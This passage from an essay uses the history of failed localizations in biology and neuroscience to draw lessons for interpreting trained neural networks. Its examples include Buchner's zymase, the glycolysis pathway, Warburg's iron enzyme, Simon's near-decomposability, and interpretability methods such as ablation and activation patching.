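# Failed localizations in biology and neuroscience, and what they teach about interpreting neural networks

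## How scientists assign a function to a part of a system

To localize a function is to say which part of a system performs it. The claims that the heart pumps blood and that a patch of the left frontal lobe controls speech are both localizations. Many of the famous localizations in biology and neurology were wrong as first stated. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to the region where he had found damage in the brain of a man who could say only a few words. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner attributed all of alcoholic fermentation to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Later researchers kept part of each claim but changed much of it.

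Interpretability researchers, who study artificial neural networks (the trained programs behind language models), now make claims of the same form, such as that one component detects a certain property of the text or that another supplies a certain fact. Their tools are new, but scientists have long inferred what a part does from what happens when they disturb it, and philosophers and historians of biology have described in some detail how this inference goes wrong.

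### Decomposition and localization

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied two strategies that guided much of this work. Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, or its task into subtasks. Localization means assigning a task or subtask to a particular part. Both are heuristics that often lead to a good model but sometimes mislead. Each must start from a phenomenon, which is the system's behaviour or capacity that is to be explained.

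Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), distinguish two ways to decompose a system. Functional decomposition starts from the overall behaviour and looks for the simpler operations that together produce it. Structural decomposition starts from the physical parts. A biochemist who lists the reactions that break down sugar has done a functional decomposition, but may not yet know which enzyme catalyses each reaction. A microscopist who draws the compartments of a cell has done a structural one, but may not know what any compartment does. People in different fields usually do the two kinds of decomposition, and it can take a long period of adjusting both lists before the operations match the parts.

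Most ways of dividing a system into parts don't help explain how it works. If a cell were diced into tiny cubes, for example, no cube would do anything that helps explain the cell. The useful parts are those that perform an operation, and finding a part's operation is good evidence that the part is real. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the example of the Golgi apparatus, which microscopists had seen in stained cells since the nineteenth century. As late as 1949, Albert Claude and George Palade argued that the staining procedure created it. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi region, where the cell packs them for export, and this finding ended serious doubt that the Golgi apparatus exists.

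In *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Bechtel argues that researchers should localize component operations rather than whole performances. He cites the neuroscientists Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez, who wrote that the brain contains no "tennis forehand area" because the stroke draws on many areas, each of which does something much simpler. Research still often begins by assigning a whole performance to one area, and Bechtel thinks this can be useful. The mistaken claim directs attention to an area that does contribute, other researchers then find more areas that matter, and they have to divide the task into simpler operations to give each area a role.

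### From one part to an integrated system

Home heating can illustrate the sequence that Bechtel and Richardson describe. Suppose we want to explain how the rooms of a house stay near twenty degrees all winter. One morning the boiler is off and the house is cold, so the owner concludes that the boiler keeps the house warm. This is a direct localization, which assigns a whole task to one part. It is a reasonable first guess, because the boiler does matter and knowing this tells her where to look next.

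She then finds that the house also goes cold when the pump fails or when someone disconnects the thermostat, so she divides the task into subtasks. The thermostat registers the temperature, the boiler heats the water, the pump moves it, and the radiators transfer the heat to the rooms. This is a complex localization, in which each subtask is assigned to its own part.

Suppose she next closes the radiator in the hall, where the thermostat hangs. The hall stays cool, so the thermostat keeps the boiler running and the bedrooms upstairs become too hot. By her earlier reasoning, the function of the hall radiator is to cool the bedrooms. That reasoning fails here because the warmth of the rooms affects the thermostat, which controls the boiler, so what each part contributes depends on the state of the rest. A system is integrated when its parts depend on one another so closely that none has a fixed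 contribution of its own. A model of an integrated system has to describe the feedback loop as well as the parts. Cells contain many such loops. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that when acetyl-CoA, a product of the breakdown of sugar, accumulates faster than the cell can use it, it inhibits an enzyme earlier in the chain that produces it.

### Near-decomposability

Scientists can study a system one part at a time only if the parts are to some degree separate. The usual name for this property, near-decomposability, comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and each room contains cubicles with poorly insulated partitions. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but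 the rooms still differ. After a few days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

Heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* at a rate *r<sub>ij</sub>* for each degree of difference between them. These rates can be written in a square table, with cubicles of the same room next to each other. In Simon's made-up example, the rates are 100 between neighbouring cubicles in one room and 1 or 2 across a room wall, so the large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal and every number outside the blocks is below some small ε. In the short run, each room in such a system behaves almost independently of the others, but in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

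Localization depends on both properties. If the parts are nearly separate, an experimenter can damage one and, for a while, attribute what changes to the loss of that part. If every part acted on every other with about equal strength, damage anywhere would change everything, and the symptoms would reflect the disturbance of the whole system. The attribution works only for a while because, as Bechtel notes, the brain keeps adapting, so the loss of one area also alters processing in others. When a neurologist examines a patient a year after an injury, those other areas will have changed too.

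Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny minority of conceivable systems but very common among actual ones, and he explained the difference with a parable about two watchmakers. Each builds watches of a thousand parts and has to stop whenever the telephone rings. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces when he puts them down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those, and so on, so an interruption destroys only the subassembly he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred at each added part, Tempus completes about 44 watches per million attempts, and Simon estimated that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. (Simon left out the time Hora spends on the subassemblies he finishes. Including it brings the ratio nearer to two thousand, which hardly affects the conclusion.) On this argument, evolution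 should mostly have produced things made of stable pieces.

Mark Povich and Carl Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, agree that the whole practice of finding out how something works from the interaction of its parts depends on near-decomposability, but add that some mechanisms lack it. A regular network of simple nodes can have organized, interacting parts but no separable groups larger than a single node and smaller than the whole network.

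### What a trained language model consists of

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. It does this by arithmetic on two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights by adjusting them little by little, over a vast amount of text, to improve the predictions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the program computes new activations for each input.

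The computation runs through a stack of layers. The program keeps a long list of numbers for each word of the input, and every layer calculates something from these lists and adds the result to them. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between words. A head working on one word takes a weighted mixture of information from the words before it. Feed-forward blocks work on each word separately. They consist of neurons, which only loosely resemble nerve cells. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple fixed function to it. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that researchers have dissected many times, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, about 37,000 neurons, and some 124 million weights.

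Engineers choose the number of layers and heads in a neural network, but training determines what each head or neuron does. We therefore know how the network divides into structural components, but not how it divides into functional ones. The boundaries between the components may not match the boundaries between operations. A head may be a working part, or it may be an arbitrary division, like one of Bechtel and Abrahamsen's cubes.

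Simon's argument for expecting near-decomposability also doesn't transfer easily to neural networks. A network isn't assembled from stable pieces. Training adjusts all the weights together, and an interruption doesn't undo earlier progress. Later layers receive the output of every earlier layer more or less directly, because each layer adds to the same running lists of numbers. Simon remarked that nerve cells and telephone wires permit strong interactions at great distances, and that where such wiring exists, nearness in space is a weaker guide to which things belong together. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a given network is nearly decomposable, and into what parts.

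### Removing, replacing and recording

The experiments come in three kinds, and yeast juice, brains and networks admit all three.

The oldest method is to remove a part and see what stops working. In the early 1900s, Arthur Harden and William Young forced the juice of crushed yeast through a filter that held back large molecules. Neither the filtered liquid nor the residue fermented sugar alone, but the two did when recombined. In brains, the removal is a lesion, caused by illness, injury or surgery. Bechtel mentions the patient H.M., who could no longer form memories of new events after the surgeon William Scoville removed much of his medial temporal lobe to relieve epilepsy. In neural networks, the equivalent is ablation, in which a researcher sets the output of a component, such as an attention head, to zero or to its average value and runs the model again. If the model correctly continued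 "The keys on the shelf" with "are" before the ablation but now predicts "is", the head was involved in handling grammatical number.

Damage to a brain area can show that the area is involved in an activity without showing what the area does. Bechtel repeats the psychologist Richard Gregory's warning that a radio may hum when a transistor is removed, but this doesn't mean the transistor was a hum suppressor. An engineer can avoid this mistake because she designed the radio knowing what its components do, whereas a neurologist has to guess. To narrow the guess, researchers look for double dissociations, in which damage to one area disrupts one activity and leaves another intact, while damage to a second area does the reverse. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because the disrupted activity may simply place a greater demand on a component that both activities use.

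Instead of removing a part, scientists can stimulate it or replace its contents. A chemist can add boiled yeast juice, in which heat has destroyed the enzymes, to fresh juice. Fermentation speeds up, so the boiled juice must supply something that survives boiling. When a surgeon passes a weak current into a particular strip of a patient's cortex, a limb moves on the opposite side of the body. The closest equivalent in neural networks is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "The keys on the shelf" and stores the activations of one component. Then she runs it on "The key on the shelf", replaces the component's activations with the stored ones, and checks whether the continuation switches from "is" to "are". If it does, the component's activity carries the difference between the two inputs. Components that handle what the two sentences share, such as being in English, will seem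 to do nothing, because the swap leaves that information unchanged.

The remaining method is to record from the system without intervening in it. Chemists measure the carbon dioxide given off by the juice and the intermediate compounds that build up in it. Neuroscientists place an electrode beside a nerve cell or put a volunteer in a scanner. Researchers working on neural networks can store every activation, and they often train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations of one layer to predict, for instance, whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present in that layer, but later layers may not use it. Scans have the same weakness, since a brain area can be active during a task without contributing to it.

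Removal, replacement and recording fail in different ways, which is a reason to use them together. According to Bechtel, researchers judge a new technique by whether its results are repeatable and form a definite pattern, whether they agree with the results of other techniques, and whether they fit theories that already seem plausible. He doubts that agreement with other techniques matters as much as people say, because a new instrument attracts interest for what older ones can't show, and the older ones can't be used to check those results.

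### Two parts, one task

The most common error in interpreting removal experiments can occur with only two parts, A and B. Suppose the task requires both, as the radiators in the house require both the boiler and the pump. Removing either part abolishes the task, so a scientist who tests only A may conclude that the function is located in A, and one who tests only B may conclude the same of B. Now suppose that either part is enough, as when either the boiler or an electric element can heat the water in the house's tank. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so neither looks involved. The table adds the cases in which the task needs A alone, or neither part.

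| The task needs | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both A and B | works | fails | fails | fails |
| either A or B | works | works | works | fails |
| A only | works | fails | works | fails |
| neither | works | works | works | works |

If removing part A stops a system from performing a task, the task might need only A, or it might need both A and B. Removing B on its own shows which is true. If the task survives each single removal, A and B might be backups for each other, or neither might be involved. Only removing both together can distinguish these cases, because the task then fails if they are backups. A researcher can also remove both parts and then restore A, which brings the task back if either part is enough but not if the task needs both.

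The number of possible joint removals grows quickly with the number of parts removed at once. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A program can remove each pair in turn, but a neurologist has to wait for patients with the right two injuries.

Redundancy also makes it hard to define a component. Craver had proposed that something is a component of a mechanism if intervening on it changes the behaviour of the whole and intervening on the whole changes it. Povich and Craver grant that this test can miss real components, since altering a redundant part may not affect the whole. They report an alternative from the philosopher Mark Couch, based on an idea in J. L. Mackie's theory of causes. Couch defines a component as an insufficient but non-redundant member of a set that is unnecessary but sufficient for the behaviour. For example, the boiler, a full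 tank and the pipe between them are sufficient for hot water. The boiler is insufficient alone, but it is non-redundant because the tank and pipe can't heat water without it. The set is unnecessary because the electric element could replace the boiler. The boiler therefore counts as a component even if removing it leaves the bath as hot as before.

### An objection from systems neuroscience

All of this assumes that the parts researchers find explain the system's behaviour. Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that this is false for some of neuroscience. They hold that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a behaviour by a system's parts, their operations and their organization, and that systems neuroscience contains good explanations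 that violate both. If they are right, defenders of mechanistic explanation must either stretch the concept to cover these cases or admit counterexamples.

Silberstein and Chemero discuss explanations that treat the brain as a graph, with nodes joined by connections. These explanations appeal to properties of the whole graph and to how activity unfolds on it. One such property is the average number of steps between pairs of nodes. This average belongs to the whole graph, so an explanation that relies on it does not locate anything in a particular node. Silberstein and Chemero apply this approach to cognitive capacities and to disorders such as schizophrenia and autism.

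In *Getting over Atomism*, Daniel Burnston replies that the argument refutes only a crude form of decomposition, which he calls atomism. Atomism holds that each part has a function that can be stated with little reference to the rest of the system, and that explanation always runs from these functions up to the whole. Burnston agrees that complex systems refute atomism, but argues that they don't refute contextualism, the view that a part's function can change with circumstances and with what other parts are doing, while within a given context one can still say which part does what. For example, when the thermostat is in the hall and the radiator beside it is closed, the owner of the house can still say what her boiler is doing. Burnston's own examples come from multiplexing, in which the same neural tissue carries different signals through rhythms in its activity.

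Other mechanists had already loosened the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the minimal definition now in broad use requires only parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon, and it allows degrees of near-decomposability. Bechtel and Richardson had devoted a late chapter of their own book to networks that seem to work without neatly separable functions. A sequel to the 2013 paper, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, objects that if a mechanistic explanation need not decompose or localize, it is hard to see what distinguishes it from any other causal explanation.

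Part of this dispute is over the word "mechanism", which an experimenter can ignore, but she does need to know how many contexts there are. If a component's function changes in a few ways that she can describe in advance, a localization that specifies its context will predict the result of the next experiment. If the function changes with nearly every input, the list of contexts grows as long as the list of observations, and Silberstein and Chemero are right about that system. Burnston's argument shows that complexity and decomposition are compatible, but not that any particular complex brain or network can be decomposed.

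Researchers replaced the failed claims about fermentation, respiration, heredity and the brain in a few recurring ways. They divided the task among several parts, or combined rival causes into one explanation. They accepted that one part can serve many functions and that one function can depend on many parts. Sometimes they abandoned the list of functions they had been trying to locate, and sometimes they found that a backup had hidden the effect of removing a part. Which of these revisions also apply to trained networks, and which depended on something peculiar to cells and brains?

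## How fermentation moved from the living yeast cell to a pathway of enzymes

Yeast ferments sugar, converting it into alcohol and carbon dioxide. When Louis Pasteur began to study fermentation in 1857, many chemists followed Justus Liebig, who thought that a decaying substance in the liquid passed its instability on to the sugar. On this theory it hardly mattered whether the yeast was alive. Pasteur grew yeast in a solution of sugar, ammonium tartrate and mineral phosphate, which contained none of the complex matter that Liebig thought decayed, and the sugar still fermented. About 95 per cent of it became alcohol and carbon dioxide, and the rest became glycerol, succinic acid, cellulose and other substances. Yeast had grown in every fermentation Pasteur studied, and he concluded that fermentation begins and ends with the life of the cells.

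Pasteur attributed fermentation to the whole yeast cell but did not claim to know how the cell carried it out. Harden (1914), in *Alcoholic Fermentation*, quotes him as "completely ignorant" of the real cause, and as neither accepting nor rejecting the idea that yeast makes something like pepsin, the digestive enzyme of the stomach. Liebig rightly complained in 1870 that Pasteur's physiological act was itself what needed explaining.

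In 1858 Moritz Traube had proposed that all fermentations were caused by enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions), which living cells produce. Chemists had already extracted one enzyme from barley that turns starch into sugar, and in 1860 Marcellin Berthelot extracted another from yeast that splits cane sugar. To test Traube's theory, someone had to break yeast cells open and see whether their contents fermented sugar. Lüdersdorff had ground a gram of yeast for an hour in 1846 and got no gas. In 1871 Marie von Manasseïn did get fermentation from ground yeast, but it still contained whole cells. Pasteur also tried grinding and freezing, without success. Harden suspected that Pasteur had chosen the wrong yeast, since one from a Paris brewery gave inactive extracts no matter how chemists prepared them. If so, Pasteur's failures were due to the strain of yeast and did not show that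 fermentation needs a living cell.

### Buchner's press juice

Eduard Buchner and his brother Hans pressed juice out of yeast to get the cell contents for medical use, not to settle this question. The juice spoiled quickly, so they added sugar as a preservative, and Eduard noticed that the mixture was fermenting.

In *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* (1897), Buchner describes grinding a kilogram of brewer's yeast with a kilogram of quartz sand and 250 grams of kieselguhr, a powdery earth, until the mixture became moist. He then added water, wrapped the paste in cloth and squeezed it at 400 to 500 atmospheres. Two pressings gave 500 cubic centimetres of clear yellow juice, of which about 300 came from inside the cells. When he mixed the juice with an equal volume of strong cane-sugar solution, it began to give off carbon dioxide within an hour and continued for days. It also fermented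 glucose, fructose and maltose, but not lactose or mannitol, which living brewer's yeast doesn't ferment either.

He then had to rule out that a few surviving cells were responsible. Chloroform did not stop the fermentation, and neither did a filter fine enough to hold back every yeast cell, although the filtered juice took about a day to start. Under the microscope he saw clotted protein and no organisms. In one mixture that had fermented for three days, he measured 2.1 grams of new alcohol, after subtracting what was already in the yeast.

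Buchner concluded that fermentation doesn't require anything as complicated as a yeast cell, and his experiments established this. He also concluded that the agent was a dissolved substance, undoubtedly a protein, which he named zymase. Heating the juice to 40 or 50 degrees clotted its proteins and destroyed most or all of its power to ferment, which is some evidence that the agent was a protein, but none of his experiments gave evidence that there was only one. They showed that the soluble contents of the cell, taken together, were enough. He also knew that the enzymes then familiar only split molecules by adding water, whereas fermentation breaks the bonds between carbon atoms, and he left open whether zymase belonged among them. Chemists could extract invertin, the yeast enzyme that splits cane sugar, from cells killed by dry heat, and alcohol precipitated it as a powder that dissolved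 easily in water. Buchner could not obtain zymase in this way, so he thought it was closer to living protoplasm than invertin is. He didn't raise the possibility that several enzymes carry out fermentation together.

Buchner also misjudged where zymase acts. He hung a parchment tube of yeast juice in sugar solution and saw gas bubbles on the outside, so he thought zymase had passed through the parchment. He inferred that yeast probably secretes it into the surrounding liquid. He withdrew the observation a year later.

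Some of Buchner's critics replied that the juice might contain fragments of living protoplasm (the historian Robert Kohler has studied how scientists received the discovery). Harden thought this very unlikely. Dried yeast heated at 100 degrees for six hours could no longer grow but still fermented sugar, and so did the powder that Buchner obtained by precipitating the juice with alcohol and ether. Calling such a powder alive would require a new conception of life. But Buchner had still assigned the whole task of fermentation to one part, though a much smaller one than the cell, so zymase was a direct localization, as Pasteur's cell had been.

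### Lactic acid as a halfway stage

In 1904 and 1905 Buchner and Jakob Meisenheimer proposed that one enzyme converts sugar into lactic acid and that another, lactacidase, splits the lactic acid into alcohol and carbon dioxide. They kept the name zymase for the first. The idea was chemically attractive because a molecule of glucose, C<sub>6</sub>H<sub>12</sub>O<sub>6</sub>, contains exactly the atoms of two molecules of lactic acid, C<sub>3</sub>H<sub>6</sub>O<sub>3</sub>, and each of these contains exactly the atoms of one molecule of alcohol, C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>6</sub>O, and one of carbon dioxide. Alkalis also turn a large part of a sugar solution into lactic acid without yeast. Buchner and Antoni (1905), in *Weitere Versuche über die zellfreie Gärung*, mention both enzymes in a footnote but keep using "zymase" for the pair, because they could not separate them in their experiments.

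The direct evidence that lactic acid was an intermediate was thin. Yeast juice sometimes contained a little lactic acid, never more than 0.2 per cent. During fermentation the amount sometimes rose and sometimes fell, by less than half a per cent of the juice. The chemist Arthur Slator then pointed out that if lactic acid is an intermediate and doesn't accumulate, yeast must ferment it at least as fast as it ferments glucose. He found that living yeast hardly fermented it, if at all. Buchner and Meisenheimer repeated the test with a pure culture, found that yeast neither forms lactic acid nor ferments it, and accepted that this counted decisively against their theory. Harden noted one remaining doubt, whether lactic acid could enter the living cell.

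They chose the wrong intermediate but were right to divide the task. Researchers who traced factual recall in language models later similarly moved from one site to several steps.

### The coferment and the phosphate

Arthur Harden first suspected, wrongly, that boiled yeast juice increases fermentation by protecting zymase from the protein-digesting enzymes in fresh juice. The boiled juice did slow the digestion, but this didn't correspond to the increase in fermentation, and he and William Young eventually traced the increase to two other causes.

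Harden and Young (1906), in *The alcoholic ferment of yeast-juice*, used a gelatin filter to split yeast juice into two inactive portions. In one test, 25 cubic centimetres of the washed residue gave off 0.4 cubic centimetres of gas from sugar, but 268 with an equal volume of boiled juice added. The enzyme, zymase, was in the residue, and it needed something that passes through the filter and survives boiling. Harden and Young named this the coferment and thought it probably exists beside zymase in the living cell. Buchner and Antoni had seen the same dependence while trying to remove another enzyme from juice through a parchment membrane. After two days, 20 cubic centimetres of their juice produced only 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide.

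The other cause was phosphate. In one experiment, juice with glucose settled at a steady 1.4 cubic centimetres of carbon dioxide every five minutes. A second portion, with added phosphate, reached about 9.5 and then fell back to 1.4 within about an hour. The extra gas came to 38 cubic centimetres, and one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of phosphate would have been 38.9. A second dose of phosphate caused a second burst, with 39 cubic centimetres of extra gas. This match suggested that phosphate was taking part in the reaction. When Harden and Young looked for the added phosphate afterwards, they found most of it attached to sugar, as a hexose diphosphate (a hexose is a sugar with six carbon atoms, such as glucose). They summed up the reaction in an equation:

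2 hexose + 2 phosphate → 2 alcohol + 2 carbon dioxide + 2 water + 1 hexose diphosphate

For every sugar molecule that ferments, another takes up two phosphate groups and stays in the juice. A second enzyme slowly removes these groups again:

hexose diphosphate + 2 water → hexose + 2 phosphate

This explains the two speeds. While free phosphate lasts, the juice ferments as fast as the first reaction allows. Once it is gone, fermentation can continue only as fast as the second reaction releases phosphate. When Harden and Young removed nearly all the phosphate from the juice, it gave 1.4 cubic centimetres of gas, and 25.8 after they added a little back.

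Harden and Young had added the coferment and the diphosphate to the account, but they couldn't say what the coferment did, and the role of the diphosphate was unclear. Two other chemists, Iwanoff and Lebedeff, thought the diphosphate was an intermediate and that all the alcohol came from its breakdown. Harden rejected this. He argued that if they were right, fermentation should be fastest when there is most diphosphate, but it slows down at that point. Living yeast also didn't ferment the compound when he supplied it from outside.

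### Neuberg's chain

In 1913, Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed that sugar splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal, a three-carbon compound. In their scheme, methylglyoxal becomes pyruvic acid, which splits into carbon dioxide and acetaldehyde, and acetaldehyde takes up hydrogen and becomes alcohol. Each step would have its own enzyme, so the scheme is a complex localization. The best-supported step was the splitting of pyruvic acid. Yeasts contain an enzyme, carboxylase, that does this as fast as they ferment the equivalent amount of sugar, so pyruvic acid passed the test that lactic acid had failed.

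To find out whether acetaldehyde really occurs on the way to alcohol, Neuberg and Elsa Reinfurth tried to catch it. Harden (1923), in the third edition of *Alcoholic Fermentation*, describes how they added sodium sulphite, which binds acetaldehyde before it can take up hydrogen. With 100 grams of sulphite to 100 grams of cane sugar, they obtained 18.65 grams of acetaldehyde, which is normally present only in traces. They also obtained 36.9 grams of glycerol, against the usual two or three. The glycerol matched the acetaldehyde molecule for molecule throughout the fermentation. (German factories used the same reaction during the First World War to make about a million kilograms of glycerol a month.)

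Wolfgang Ostwald objected that removing a product draws more material into the reaction that forms it, so a trap can turn a minor side reaction into a main one. Harden accepted this as an inherent weakness of the method. The exact match between the amounts of acetaldehyde and glycerol reduces the worry, because it suggests the hydrogen that would have gone to acetaldehyde went to another compound instead. Neuberg and Reinfurth got the same effect with dimedone, a neutral substance that binds acetaldehyde, so the sulphite's alkalinity was not the cause.

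Neuberg's chain did not include phosphate or the coferment, although Harden and Young had shown that yeast juice needs both to ferment sugar. Neuberg was also wrong to include methylglyoxal. In 1932, Karl Lohmann found that muscle extract without the small molecule glutathione could no longer convert methylglyoxal but still produced lactic acid from its stored carbohydrate.

### Poisons and the Embden-Meyerhof pathway

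Biochemists could also find intermediates by poisoning an enzyme, because the compounds before the blocked step build up and a chemist can isolate them. In 1930 Ragnar Nilsson found that yeast preparations with fluoride accumulate phosphoglyceric acid, a three-carbon acid that carries a phosphate group. With iodoacetate, hexose diphosphate and three-carbon sugar phosphates accumulate instead, so iodoacetate must block an earlier step.

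Iodoacetate reacts with many proteins, so it may inhibit more than one of them. The compound that accumulates when a step is blocked also need not be the one directly before that step. For example, phosphoglyceric acid exists in two forms that readily change into each other, and the one that accumulates most under fluoride is the earlier of the two in the pathway.

In 1933 Gustav Embden, who worked on muscle, proposed a sequence that contained these compounds. Otto Meyerhof and others corrected and completed it by about 1940. Two phosphate groups attach to the sugar, and the resulting hexose diphosphate splits into two three-carbon sugar phosphates. Each loses hydrogen, picks up a free phosphate, and passes through phosphoglyceric acid to pyruvic acid. Yeast then turns pyruvic acid into alcohol by Neuberg's last two steps. In muscle, pyruvic acid takes up the hydrogen itself and becomes lactic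 acid, which Buchner and Meisenheimer had suspected was an intermediate in yeast.

Yeast uses twelve enzymes to do the work that Buchner had assigned to zymase. The diphosphate is an intermediate, as Iwanoff and Lebedeff had thought, though they were wrong about some of the other steps. Harden had also concluded that two three-carbon sugars, glyceraldehyde and dihydroxyacetone, could not be intermediates because yeast fermented them too slowly. The phosphates of these two sugars are intermediates. Slator's test was sound, but chemists had applied it to the free sugars instead of their phosphates.

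### Why a chain was not enough

Each step in the fermentation pathway uses the product of the step before it, but the pathway also depends on two small molecules that carry material between steps. Adenosine triphosphate (ATP) has three phosphate groups in a row. Enzymes can transfer the last one to another molecule, leaving adenosine diphosphate (ADP). Nicotinamide adenine dinucleotide (NAD) accepts hydrogen at one step, becoming NADH, and gives it up at another. NAD was the main thing missing from Harden and Young's filtered residue, but the boiled juice that revived it also contained ATP, ADP and magnesium. Harden and Young had given one name to the contents of a fraction, as Buchner had done with zymase.

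For each molecule of glucose, the exchanges are these:

| Stage | ATP | NAD |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose to hexose diphosphate | 2 spent | none |
| Hexose diphosphate to two three-carbon sugar phosphates | none | none |
| These to two molecules of phosphoglyceric acid | 2 made | 2 take up hydrogen |
| These to two molecules of pyruvic acid | 2 made | none |
| These to two molecules of acetaldehyde and two of carbon dioxide | none | none |
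| Acetaldehyde to two molecules of alcohol | none | 2 give up hydrogen |
| **Balance** | **2 gained** | **no change** |

The first stage uses ATP, which the pathway makes only later, so fermentation can't start unless some is already present. Cells contain little NAD compared with the sugar they ferment, so each NAD molecule has to be reused many times. If the last enzyme fails, all the NAD soon carries hydrogen, and the reaction six steps earlier, which needs NAD without hydrogen, stops. Someone who removed the last enzyme and measured only the earlier reaction might wrongly conclude that the last enzyme performs that reaction.

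This explains the glycerol in Neuberg's sulphite experiment. With the acetaldehyde bound, NADH passes its hydrogen to one of the three-carbon sugar phosphates, which becomes glycerol. Only half of each sugar molecule then goes on to make ATP, so the yeast makes two ATP molecules per sugar, the same number it spends.

The balance also explains the hexose diphosphate that had puzzled Harden. Leaving out water, a glucose molecule that ferments completely gives:

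glucose + 2 phosphate + 2 ADP → 2 alcohol + 2 carbon dioxide + 2 ATP

A living cell spends the two ATP on growth and upkeep, which restores the ADP and the phosphate. Yeast juice doesn't grow, and its enzymes for splitting ATP are weak. It still contains plenty of sugar, however, and the enzymes at the top of the pathway use the ATP on that:

glucose + 2 ATP → hexose diphosphate + 2 ADP

Adding the two lines cancels the ATP and ADP and leaves Harden and Young's equation, in which one sugar molecule is fermented and another is stored as diphosphate. A diphosphate molecule can continue down the pathway, but it then takes up two free phosphates and produces four ATP, enough to make two new diphosphate molecules. Diphosphate therefore accumulates until the free phosphate runs out. After that, the pathway can go only as fast as the other enzyme releases phosphate from the diphosphate. When Meyerhof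 added an ATP-splitting enzyme to yeast juice in 1945, the juice fermented the sugar without storing diphosphate.

Harden's argument against Iwanoff and Lebedeff assumed that more of an intermediate makes the reaction faster. This holds if the next step needs nothing else. The steps after the diphosphate need free phosphate, ADP and oxidized NAD, and fermentation in his yeast juice slowed because the phosphate had run out. Living yeast probably failed to ferment the diphosphate because too little of it entered the cells.

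Between Neuberg's chain and the finished pathway, biochemists changed several of the intermediates, added some enzymes, and revised the organization from a line to a line with two loops through it. The loops make the pathway an integrated system in Bechtel and Richardson's sense. Each enzyme still catalyses one reaction that a chemist can study in a test tube, but its speed in the cell depends on the other enzymes and on how fast the rest of the cell uses ATP. This gives a chemical meaning to Pasteur's observation that yeast grows as it ferments, because growth consumes ATP and so supplies the ADP and phosphate that fermentation needs. Meyerhof's added enzyme could also supply them in a flask without any living cells.

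## How two rival causes of cellular respiration were joined in one chain

Yeast that ferments sugar makes two molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose and leaves most of the energy in the alcohol. Cells with oxygen can oxidize glucose completely, to carbon dioxide and water, and make about thirty. Scientists first looked for this process, cellular respiration, outside the cells. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier described breathing as a slow combustion in the lungs. Liebig placed the combustion in the blood. According to Warburg (1931), in *The oxygen-transferring ferment of respiration*, Liebig believed that the iron in the blood pigment burns the food and that no other living material contains iron. In 1877 Oertmann, working in Eduard Pflüger's laboratory in Bonn, replaced the blood of frogs with salt solution and found that they used about as much oxygen as before. The blood therefore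 carries oxygen to the tissues, which consume it.

Sugar can stand in air for years without burning, so something in cells must make it react with oxygen at body temperature. The German chemists Otto Warburg and Heinrich Wieland gave rival explanations. Warburg thought that an enzyme containing iron makes the oxygen more reactive, while Wieland thought that enzymes loosen the hydrogen in food so that it can leave the molecule. When Warburg won the Nobel Prize in 1931, Time described a ten-year dispute between them over whether respiration needs iron.

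### Warburg's iron enzyme

Warburg proposed in 1914 that iron is the catalyst of respiration. In the early 1920s he tested the idea on a model without living matter. He heated blood until it turned to charcoal, which still contained iron, and shook the charcoal with air and a solution of amino acids. The charcoal oxidized the amino acids, and a little cyanide stopped the reaction, just as it stops respiration in cells. This made it plausible that cells use iron in the same way, but a model can only show that a mechanism is possible.

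Cyanide binds to other metals besides iron, so its effect on respiration was not enough to identify the catalyst. Warburg found better evidence with carbon monoxide, which competes with oxygen for iron and inhibits respiration less when more oxygen is present. Chemists had known since 1891 that light can split carbon monoxide from iron, and Warburg considered this reaction specific to iron. In 1926 he and Fritz Kubowitz put living cells in a mixture of carbon monoxide and oxygen. The cells stopped respiring in the dark and resumed in the light.

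He then used the light to find out what kind of iron compound it was. Cells contain only about one gram of this iron in ten million grams of material, which was too little for him to extract and analyse. Instead, he illuminated the inhibited cells with one wavelength at a time and measured how much their respiration increased. For two wavelengths, the calculation is

β<sub>1</sub>/β<sub>2</sub> = (W<sub>1</sub>/W<sub>2</sub>) × (i<sub>2</sub>/i<sub>1</sub>)

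where β is how strongly the enzyme absorbs the light, *W* is the increase in respiration, and *i* is the number of light quanta supplied. If blue light increases respiration ten times as much as the same number of quanta of yellow light, the enzyme absorbs blue ten times as strongly. Warburg and his colleagues eventually measured 31 wavelengths. They found a tall absorption band in the blue and smaller ones in the green and yellow, which is the pattern of a haemin, an iron compound of the kind found in blood pigment.

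Warburg also tested the method on a known haemin whose spectrum he had measured directly. He let the haemin catalyse the oxidation of the amino acid cysteine in a test tube, inhibited it with carbon monoxide, and calculated its spectrum from the effect of light. The calculated spectrum agreed with the measured one.

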